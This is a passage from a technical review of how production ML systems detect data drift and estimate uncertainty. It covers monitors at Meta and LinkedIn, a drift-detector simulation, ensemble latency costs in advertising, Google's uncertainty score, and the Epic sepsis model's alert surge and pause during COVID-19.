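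GATE's precision averaged 2.9 times the baseline's for one model and 1.3 times for the other, which gives the 2.1-fold improvement in the paper's abstract. The baseline was an earlier academic method, not the KS test. Like GATE, it compares each day with similar past days, but it treats every feature equally. The Wasserstein-1 test matched GATE at some severity levels.

The result supports grouping features, but it is based on very few failures. For the first model, 17% to 33% of days were failures, depending on the limits, so the month contained only about five at the strictest setting. For the second, 44% to 59% of days were failures, so an alarm every day would have had that same precision, and no method could have much more than doubled it. The researchers could also identify the right threshold only after they knew which days had failed, but a live monitor needs one in advance.

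Shankar and colleagues add that GATE reduced alert fatigue among engineers on call, but they don't give the number of alarms before and after GATE was introduced. Their study is good evidence that Meta's engineers rejected a noisy alarm and that a better design was possible, but weaker evidence about how GATE performed over years of use.

### What companies reported later

*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a LinkedIn monitor with a similar purpose and reports that it had run on most of the company's production models for over a year. It tracks daily statistics for each model's inputs and outputs. A neural network predicts each statistic's normal range from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week, and a second stage checks whether the observed value is abnormal. AlerTiger then filters the results by the model's traffic and the feature's importance, and emails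 the model's owners one combined report.

LinkedIn trained AlerTiger on examples that model owners and other experts had labelled. Meta's team had ruled out collecting labels for each new model because engineers wanted monitoring immediately. LinkedIn avoids this delay by training one detector on many kinds of data and applying it to new models without adjustment. In a comparison with five standard forecasting methods, AlerTiger caught every anomaly, and 47% of its alarms were correct, compared with 43% to 45% for the others. The high share of false alarms may help explain why LinkedIn filters and combines alarms before anyone sees them.

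AlerTiger is one of the detectors that a company adopted and kept, at least for that first year. Xu and colleagues say that it found several faults, and that fixing them led to significant gains in business metrics.

A later account from Meta (2024) covers the models that choose its advertisements. Monitors tuned to normal patterns of traffic and predictions look for abnormal features, and software automatically keeps them out of use. Another system tests each new version of a model before it goes live, and Meta says this has reduced the number of corrupted versions by 74% in two years. The account also describes a system that measures feature importance in real time. In 2023, Shankar and colleagues had called weighting alarms by feature importance infeasible at Meta's scale, partly because importance changes whenever a model is retrained.

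Meta does not say which detection algorithms it uses or how often they raise false alarms. Because the blocking is automatic, a false alarm does not require anyone to respond at night, but it temporarily removes a working feature from the model.

### A simulation of 30 days without drift

Companies rarely publish counts of their false alarms. Singh (2026), cited in the first section, tried to supply some by simulation. The simulation drew on a public dataset that researchers commonly use to predict income, which covers about 30,000 people and has 14 features, such as age. Each simulated day, five detectors compared a random batch from this dataset with the reference set. Every alarm was false because the underlying distribution never changed.

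Besides the KS test and the PSI, the simulation included three detectors that test all features together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar rows are within and between the two sets. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates how much the two distributions differ at each point. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old rows from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.6.

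In a separate experiment, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The last column shows how often each detector flagged the shift with batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Share of drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
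| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |

The PSI's result for batches of 50 matches the formula's prediction. Each ten-bin feature exceeds 0.2 by chance about 35% of the time, so with 14 independent features at least one will exceed it nearly every day. For batches of 100, however, the same calculation gives only about seven days with an alarm, and the simulation found 29. Rare values are a probable cause, because when a bin is nearly empty, the logarithm becomes large and the approximation fails. The advice not to use the PSI on batches below about 200 is sound for data like these, but the limit will depend on the number of features and how many rare values they have.

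MMD's low number of false alarms doesn't count in its favor, because it also never detected a 20-year increase in people's ages. Singh attributes this to its default settings, which are insensitive to a change in a single feature.

The KS figures are harder to believe. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30, but the table shows 0.2 to 0.4. The expected number would be somewhat lower if the features are related or if some columns have only a few possible values, since the KS test produces fewer false alarms on such columns. But even a single test a day should produce false alarms on 1.5 days in 30.

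The paper's treatment of the Bonferroni correction may explain part of this. It gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. It also says the correction substantially reduced false alarms, yet its tables show identical numbers with and without it for the KS test, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. MMD and LSDD each run one test a day, so in 30 days each should give false alarms on about 1.5 days at the 5% level and 0.2 days at 0.007. Across all batch sizes, MMD averaged 0.18 days and LSDD 0.34. The corrected and uncorrected versions may therefore both have run at the stricter level by mistake.

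The simulation is useful evidence about the PSI, where theory supports its results, but it can't show that the KS test raises few alarms or what the correction achieves. It also covers only one small dataset, with batches of at most 500 rows, while the difficulties at Google and Meta came from far larger datasets.

### When a real shift does no harm

Better statistics can reduce alarms that come from chance. They can't tell whether a real change matters to the model.

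Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 5% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones, and a fifth of applicants are young. Its overall error rate is 8%. If the share of young applicants doubles to two fifths, the error rate rises to 11%. If the model is instead wrong about 8% of each group, the same change leaves the error rate at 8%. The KS test and the PSI use only the applicants' ages, so they give the same result in both cases.

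LinkedIn's filter partly solves this problem, because a shift in a feature that the model barely uses is less likely to hurt performance. But age could be important to both of the lender's models. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing where the model makes mistakes, and the labels that would show this often arrive late.

Some researchers therefore use disagreement between models, the same signal that ensembles use, as a substitute for labels. When models disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, so unusually frequent disagreement on a new batch suggests that the deployed model may be making more mistakes.

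*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a monitor called D3M. For each input, the last layer of its network produces a range of plausible scores instead of a single set, and the average gives the model's actual prediction. To set the alarm threshold, D3M takes many batches of familiar data. For each batch, it draws many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the actual predictions. In deployment, it does the same with new, unlabelled data and raises an alarm if the disagreement rate is higher than in, say, 95% of the familiar batches.

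D3M needs one test per model, whereas a KS monitor needs one per feature. At the 5% level, D3M would raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 daily checks, while tests on 200 features would raise about 300 over the same period. D3M also doesn't need the training data once it is running, which matters in hospitals, where privacy rules may forbid keeping that data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it detects harmful shifts and avoids flagging harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about the shift and the correct labels.

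Those assumptions exclude some important failures. Like any monitor that reads only inputs, D3M can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Its alternative models can also agree on a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these models are too similar, because only the last layer varies. To get more disagreement, they pick each alternative model's label at random according to the estimated probabilities. This makes the disagreement rate depend heavily on the original model's confidence, so D3M, like monitors that estimate accuracy from confidence, will probably miss some errors that the model makes with high confidence.

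Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on recorded data: heart-disease records from different hospitals, two sets of everyday photographs, microscope slides of lymph nodes, and a large set of hospital records for predicting whether a patient would die within 14 days. They consider it well suited to clinical monitoring, but these experiments did not include a live system where staff received its alarms.

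## Ensembles and the latency budget in advertising and recommendation systems

D3M can measure disagreement with little computation because its alternative models differ only in their last layer. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the older methods that this idea builds on, run a whole network several times for each prediction. That is hard to do in advertising, where a model may have to handle more than 100,000 requests a second while people wait for a page to load.

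No published report seems to document a company removing an uncertainty method from production because it was too slow, so the evidence is indirect. Companies have reported the losses that delays caused and which methods they thought required too much computation, and Google has described replacing some ensembles that it used for a purpose other than estimating uncertainty.

### How repeated predictions show uncertainty

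A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five or ten, that share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere.

Suppose five models estimate the chance that a user will click on an ad. For a familiar advertiser they give 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.0% and 2.1%. For a new one they give 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.0% and 5.0%. The average is 2% in both cases, but the second estimate is much less certain.

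Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on to get a spread of predictions from one network.

### The 2019 case for ensembles

The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They trained several methods on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. For ad clicks, they took a public dataset of 37 million examples from the advertising company Criteo and replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones, which roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time.

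The table shows the median results over the altered data. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Calibration error, photographs | Calibration error, ad clicks | Brier score, ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1× | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.385 |
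| Temperature scaling | About 1× | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | Slightly over 1× | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.379 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 128× | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10× | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.366 |

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's internal scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data.

On photographs, the ensemble's calibration error was less than a third of the single network's. Doubling the number of filters in single networks did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's larger size alone does not explain the difference. Five members were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

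The results for ad clicks are less favourable. The ensemble ranked ads best and had the lowest Brier score at most levels of shift, but its median calibration error was no better than the single network's. Calibration matters in advertising because auctions use the predicted probabilities to set prices. Temperature scaling made the single network's calibration worse.

Ovadia and colleagues acknowledged that the best methods tended to need the most computing power and memory, and left reducing those requirements to future research. Two years later, *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) proposed new measures of uncertainty quality for weather prediction and also left computing and memory requirements to future work.

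Later comparisons have narrowed the case for ensembles. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates don't enable reliable out-of-distribution detection on tabular medical data. Hofman and colleagues measured small gains, and Li and colleagues argued against ensembles. These results are about recognizing unfamiliar inputs, so they don't overturn the 2019 finding that ensembles are better calibrated on distorted photographs.

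### What five members cost to serve

An ensemble of five models needs five times the computation and memory of one. If the models run one after another, it also takes five times as long. Running them in parallel on separate machines avoids most of the delay, but the system still has to wait for the slowest model.

Suppose each member answers within 20 milliseconds 99% of the time. If their delays are independent, the chance that at least one takes longer is

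$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

Nearly one request in 20 would then miss a limit that a single model misses once in 100 requests. To get back to one in 100, each member would have to answer within the limit 99.8% of the time. With the ten members in the 2019 experiment, 9.6% of requests would miss the limit.

Real delays are rarely independent. A surge in traffic can slow every member at once, so late answers overlap and the figure is usually below 4.9%. A system can also use only the answers that arrive in time, but its estimate of disagreement then comes from fewer models. Monte Carlo dropout can run its copies as one batch on a single processor, which avoids waiting for separate machines but still multiplies the computation.

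The travel site Booking.com deliberately slowed its service for some users to measure how delay affects sales. According to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the company's paper, about 30% more latency reduced conversion, the rate at which visitors become customers, by about 0.5%. The experiment did not involve an uncertainty method, and a well-built parallel ensemble might add much less than 30%. Still, the result explains why a team would demand a measurable benefit before accepting any delay.

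Computation is a separate obstacle. As of 2024, Booking.com ran more than 480 models that made 400 billion predictions a day, with latency below 20 milliseconds, according to InfoQ (2026). Replacing every model with a five-member ensemble would raise that to 2 trillion model runs a day, even if it added no latency. Few teams would need an ensemble for every model, but each five-member ensemble they do use would need five times as many runs as a single model.

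### Google's cheap uncertainty score

An advertising system can learn about a new ad only by showing it. Google's engineers wanted to know how uncertain the model's predictions were, to help them decide how often to show such ads. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, required an uncertainty estimate that takes about as long to compute as the prediction itself. This ruled out standard confidence intervals, which would have meant inverting a matrix with billions of rows.

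Their model was a logistic regression. It added up one weight for each feature of a search and an ad, such as a word or the advertiser's name, and converted the total, called the log-odds, into a probability. The model learned continuously from new clicks. Each weight had its own learning rate, which limited how far one new example could move it and fell as more examples with that feature arrived.

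The uncertainty score adds up the learning rates of the features that are present:

$$u(x) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha\,x_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here α is a constant and x_i is the value of feature i, which is at most 1. n_i measures how much the model has learned about the feature. It is a small constant plus the sum of the squared gradients, the error signals that drove past updates. If n is 10,000 for a common search word and 4 for a new advertiser, the word adds α/100 to the score and the advertiser adds α/2, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the advertiser.

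The score is an upper limit on how far one more example could move the log-odds. The gap between a predicted probability and the outcome is never more than 1, so no weight can move by more than its learning rate. The model already stores n_i for training, so computing the score takes only one extra sum.

The uncertainty score was harder to check, because nobody observes the true probability of a click, only whether someone clicked. The team therefore trained a model on real data and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They replaced the real clicks with artificial ones drawn from those probabilities, then trained their usual model on the result. That model's errors were larger where the uncertainty score was higher. The score did about as well as a bootstrap of 32 models, each trained on a random part of the data, and the bootstrap took far more computation.

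This test compared two methods and did not involve Google replacing a bootstrap it had been using. The artificial clicks came from a fixed model, so the test contained no drift. If people lost interest in a well-known advertiser, the score would probably stay low, because n_i never falls.

Another option was to speed up the bootstrap itself. *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning* (Qin, Petricek and colleagues, 2013) described a Microsoft method several times faster than traditional ones.

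McMahan and colleagues also tried two techniques related to the academic methods to improve accuracy. Averaging models trained on different subsets of the features made predictions slightly worse. Training with dropout never improved accuracy and usually reduced it. Monte Carlo dropout requires a network trained with dropout, so it would probably have made this model less accurate as well as slower.

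Advertisers may also need uncertainty estimates less than hospitals or banks do, because clicks arrive quickly. Google's team compared each prediction with its outcome before training on it, and could see the results hour by hour. They also used a calibration layer, which corrects the predictions if, for example, ads with a predicted click rate of 2% get clicks 3% of the time. This academic technique takes little compute and fits easily into a production system, but it can't check predictions for ads that nobody sees.

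### The ensembles that Google replaced

By 2022, Google's model for search ads was a neural network with billions of weights. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) lists "ensembling many models" among the techniques that improved accuracy significantly but were not worth the trade-offs. Another was full variational Bayesian inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. Ovadia's team had tested both kinds of method for estimating uncertainty, but Anil and colleagues discuss them as ways to improve predictions.

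They also found that an ensemble was less accurate than a single network that used the same amount of compute. They think this is partly because their model sees each example only once. Another likely reason is that most of its learned parameters are in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and other categories. Ovadia's ad model also saw each example once, and there the ensemble did better than a single network. But that ensemble had ten networks, each the same size as the single one, so the two results don't conflict.

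In this system, an ensemble would have difficulty beating a single model with the same serving costs. Doubling the number of hidden layers improved accuracy by 0.13%, which the team considers significant, and raised serving costs by only 10%, whereas adding a second complete model would roughly double them.

Google did use small ensembles to make predictions more consistent between training runs. Two copies of a network trained on the same data can give noticeably different predictions. Google measures this disagreement with the relative prediction difference, which is the average gap between the two copies' predictions as a share of their mean. An ensemble of three reduced it from 17% to 12% for the ad model. Without consistent predictions, an improvement seen in an experiment may disappear when the team retrains the model for production.

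The team then found a remedy that needed less computation. In many neural networks, each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The sudden change of slope at zero makes training runs more likely to diverge. Google's replacement, SmeLU, rounds off this corner with a short curve. According to Anil and colleagues, it brought the difference below 10% with a single network and improved accuracy by 0.1%. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) reports a difference of 7.5% in production, with no loss of accuracy relative to the ensemble.

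*Reproducibility in Deep Learning and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) says that replacing ensembles with SmeLU makes training and serving substantially more efficient, because the system no longer has to look up parameters for every ensemble member. This is the closest published case to a company removing an uncertainty method because of latency. But the ensembles were meant to make predictions reproducible, and the reports emphasize compute use and complexity rather than latency.

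Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty from the same disagreement between models that Google wanted to remove. If a new activation function makes copies of a model agree more often, an ensemble of those copies may produce lower uncertainty estimates even where its predictions are no better.

Some advertising companies seem to use uncertainty estimates at scale, so high traffic doesn't rule out every such method. *Unleash the Power of Context* (2023) cites a 2022 conference paper by Jan Hartman and Davorin Kopič on using model uncertainty for exploration in real-time bidding "at Extreme Scale".

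### What the cheaper substitutes give up

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". In Google's ad system, a single large teacher improved the student's accuracy by about 0.4% without adding computation at serving time. If the teacher is an ensemble, the student learns the members' average prediction but not how much they disagree. In the earlier example, the student would predict 2% for both advertisers. Engineers can train the student to predict the spread as well, but that prediction may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

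Shared-weight ensembles use one network for most of the computation and several versions of a small part, such as the last layer. If that layer accounts for 1% of the work, five versions need only 4% more computation than one. But the members are less independent, because if the shared layers make an unfamiliar ad look like a familiar one, every member gets the same misleading information. The similar shortcut of applying dropout only to the last layer did worse than the single network in Ovadia's text experiment. It gave more confidence to wrong answers, especially on completely unfamiliar text.

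Single-pass methods get an uncertainty estimate from one run of one model. The simplest method uses the predicted probability, which temperature scaling can adjust. For a model that predicts clicks, temperature scaling never changes the order of the predictions, so it can't distinguish a well-supported 2% prediction from a poorly supported one. McMahan's score can, but its guarantee relies on the simple structure of logistic regression and doesn't apply directly to a deep network.

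A team can also keep the full ensemble but run it on fewer requests. Running four extra members on 1% of requests, after the user has received an answer, would add 4% to the computation and no delay. This might be enough to monitor overall disagreement among the members, much as developers of language-model agents leave repeated sampling to offline evaluation. It can't affect the decision the user has already seen.

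### When the data stream does not wait

Research has measured what happens when test-time adaptation, a related technique, can't keep up with incoming data. The technique adjusts a model to changed data without labels, often by making the model's predictions more confident. Researchers usually test such methods on a fixed dataset and supply the next images only after the adjustment finishes.

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) tested methods without pausing the incoming data while each method adapted the model. In the main test, new batches of distorted photographs arrived as fast as the original model could classify them. A method that took three times as long could adapt to only one batch in three, and the most recently adapted model classified the others. The unmodified model misclassified 82.0% of the images.

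| Method | Share of batches used to adapt | Error when the data wait | Error when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | All | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| TENT | 1 in 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| TTAC-NQ | 1 in 12 | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| MEMO | 1 in 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 1 in 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

DDA uses an image generator to remove the distortion from each picture. With unlimited time, it beat AdaBN, which only updates simple statistics inside the network. But when images arrived at full speed, DDA adapted so rarely that it did no better than a network with no adaptation.

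A slow method can also increase the error. On a smaller set of images in which some categories were much more common than others, a method called RoTTA reduced the error from 43.5% to 26.5% when incoming data was held until the method was ready. When the data wasn't held, RoTTA's error was 49.0%, higher than the unmodified model's.

Accounting for speed didn't reverse every result. EATA, which quickly selects the images worth adapting to, had the lowest error in the main test both before (52.0%) and after (55.6%) speed was taken into account. SHOT's error fell slightly, from 59.9% to 59.1%, perhaps because adapting to every batch was unnecessary.

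The test was demanding because it assumed that data arrive as fast as the bare model can process them. When the team slowed the stream, the slower methods recovered and the ranking changed again. *Tempora* (2026) ran more than 750 timed evaluations of such methods and also found that rankings without a time limit do not predict rankings with one. A team choosing between these methods therefore needs to test them with its own hardware and traffic levels.

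## A sepsis alert paused in the pandemic

A hospital model that updates its risk scores every 20 minutes has no latency problem, but busy staff have limited attention for its alerts. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from its sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

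Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treating it early saves lives. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

The model predicts risk and is not itself a robustness method. It gives a single number per patient with no uncertainty estimate, and unlike a sepsis predictor from San Diego, it can't withhold a prediction when a patient's data are unfamiliar. Nurses noticed the change, and the published accounts mention no drift detector at Michigan. The case therefore doesn't show an academic robustness method failing, but it allows a fairly concrete guess at what one would have added.

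### What a score of 6 means

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, built the Epic Sepsis Model with data from three healthcare organizations, which did not include Michigan. The model is a logistic regression, like Google's early ad model, and its inputs come from the patient's record, including antibiotics.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is supposed to be the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan sends an alert at 6 or above, a threshold that a hospital committee chose from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. If the scores are calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 will not develop sepsis in that time. An alert asks staff to reassess the patient, watch more closely and change the treatment if necessary.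 Those steps can be worth taking for a 6% risk of a deadly condition if staff have the time.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues collected scores from 24 hospitals in four US health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and late April 2020. They lined up the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and applied the same alert rule everywhere, with a threshold score of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

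| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| First after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Second after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Third after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Fifth after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert more than doubled. This share generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones. Michigan's nurses were therefore right about the volume of alerts, and the cause was probably not a local fault.

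### Sicker patients or a worse model

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to trigger an alert. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in total alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14% and left the total at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from newly admitted or sicker patients, or from higher scores for patients who were no more likely to have sepsis.

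The last possibility is distribution shift, which Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) present as the cause in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In this letter, they call the alerts "spurious" and argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since COVID-19 also causes fever. That would be concept drift. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired the committee that stopped the alerts, so the account is informed, but it gives no accuracy figures. Singh also co-wrote the 24-hospital study, which came out four months later. He and his coauthors were more cautious there. They allowed for both explanations and acknowledged that they had not measured accuracy.

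Alert counts alone can't show whether patients were sicker or the model had got worse. Suppose 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, or 114 of the 953. If patients were sicker and the model worked as well as before, about 164 of the later 1,363 alerts would be correct. If the model had got worse and all the extra alerts were false, 114 of the 1,363 would be correct, or about 8%.

To tell 12% from 8%, a hospital would need to check the outcomes of roughly 1,100 alerts from each period, by a standard calculation (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). The average hospital in the study had 57 alerts a day in the third week. At that rate, collecting enough would have taken about 19 days, and somewhat longer because one patient can trigger alerts on several days.

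Later evidence suggests that the two explanations overlap. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Sicker patients may therefore both trigger more alerts and make the model less accurate.

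Kamran and colleagues also cite the same study as finding that the model separated septic from non-septic patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against the idea that the model stopped working on COVID-19 patients, but it concerns only how the model ranked patients. If COVID-19 added three points to the score of every patient who had it, their ranking would stay the same, but many more of them would pass the alert threshold of 6.

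### How good the alerts were before COVID-19

Most of Michigan's alerts were already false before the pandemic. University researchers checked the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations, and 12% of those flags were correct. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

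Much of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the Medical Xpress version of that release (2021), Karandeep Singh says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but rests on an imprecise definition based on billing codes.

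A model that learns from such data can perform well by relying on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. To measure how much the Epic model depended on these signs, Kamran and colleagues analyzed 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician suspects sepsis.

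| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision at 6 | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The precision in the last row is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. In 85% of cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so the last row applies to most septic patients.

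Part of the drop occurred because early prediction is harder. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The test may also be a little harsh, because septic patients often had only a few hours of scores before the cut-off, while many others had days in which to reach a high maximum. That could help explain an AUROC below 0.5, but it doesn't show that the early alerts were useful.

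The choice of scores can therefore completely change the assessment of the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers have found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model.

### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic objected to the 2021 validation in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants "to cast a wide net", and that nurses and attending physicians should use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

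Epic has a point about nurses, since they were the ones who complained at Michigan. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's own recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases missed at 6. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a real benefit, about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

Some evidence also suggests that the original model helped elsewhere. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports on a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which the alerts led to patients getting antibiotics sooner. The alerts went to both clinicians and pharmacists in the emergency department, who could act on them directly. But Kamran and colleagues cite another emergency-department study that found no improvement.

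Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), and released it in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and trains on each hospital's own past patients.

The best evidence so far on the new version comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 patient encounters at Michigan and three other health systems, where the new version sent the alerts and the old one ran silently. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders, the new version's was still between 0.80 and 0.90. This is a large improvement where Kamran's team had found a weakness.

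Most alerts are still false. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients became septic within the first hour, before they had the blood count the model needs for a reliable early score. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all Michigan cases.

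An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the new version's local training addresses the variation between hospitals. Local training probably helps, but all four systems had tuned the model locally and their results still varied widely. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital can't safely copy another's.

The study counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make itself count as correct. The study also did not measure whether patients did better.

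The Michigan hospital resumed alerts from the original model before it switched to the new one in late 2024. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### What a drift detector could have added

A drift detector on the daily alert rate would probably have fired before the pause. At a hospital of average size for the study, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level could have detected the rise from 9% to 15% in the second week after the first case, even with one day's data. With a Bonferroni correction for monitoring 200 quantities, the test would have fired in the third week instead.

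The population stability index might have missed the change. The index is only 0.10, half the common alarm threshold of 0.2, when the share of patients with an alert rises from 9% to 21%. It would be at least 0.10 if computed on the full range of scores, and might have passed 0.2.

An alarm in the second week would have given Michigan a week or two of warning. Its main use would have been to start a check of the model's accuracy sooner, since hospitals already knew that a pandemic had started and had cancelled the surgery themselves.

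The committee could not have chosen a response from the alarm alone. Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses to unexpected events of this kind, but say that the choice depends on the cause, which the alarm does not identify.

Retraining was hardly an option in April 2020. The original model has fixed weights, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, and there were few completed COVID-19 cases to train on. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, concludes that developers could have adjusted its models for the pandemic only in retrospect, because nobody could foresee how the data would change.

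Raising the alert threshold would have been a good response if COVID-19 had increased everyone's scores without changing how patients ranked. But if patients really were at greater risk, a higher threshold would have reduced the workload by missing some who had sepsis.

Switching the alerts off makes sense if they add little to what staff already know, or if staff can't respond to them. It may be right even when the alerts are accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection, so the procedures may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

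The pause probably did little harm, because Kamran's results suggest that clinicians usually suspected sepsis already when an alert fired. The committee didn't have those results in 2020, and a drift detector could not have supplied them. The model had relied on clinicians' orders from the beginning, so comparing new data with old would not have revealed that reliance.

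## Models that decline to answer: a sepsis predictor in San Diego and eye screening in Thailand

Unlike the Epic model, some models can abstain, meaning they give no prediction when an input seems unfamiliar or unreliable. Two such models have been used in clinics and documented in detail. COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor at the University of California San Diego (UC San Diego), uses an academic method called conformal prediction to abstain. Google's eye-screening software in Thailand rejected photographs below a quality threshold, which caused enough trouble that the team changed what happened to patients whose photographs failed.

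### Conformal prediction

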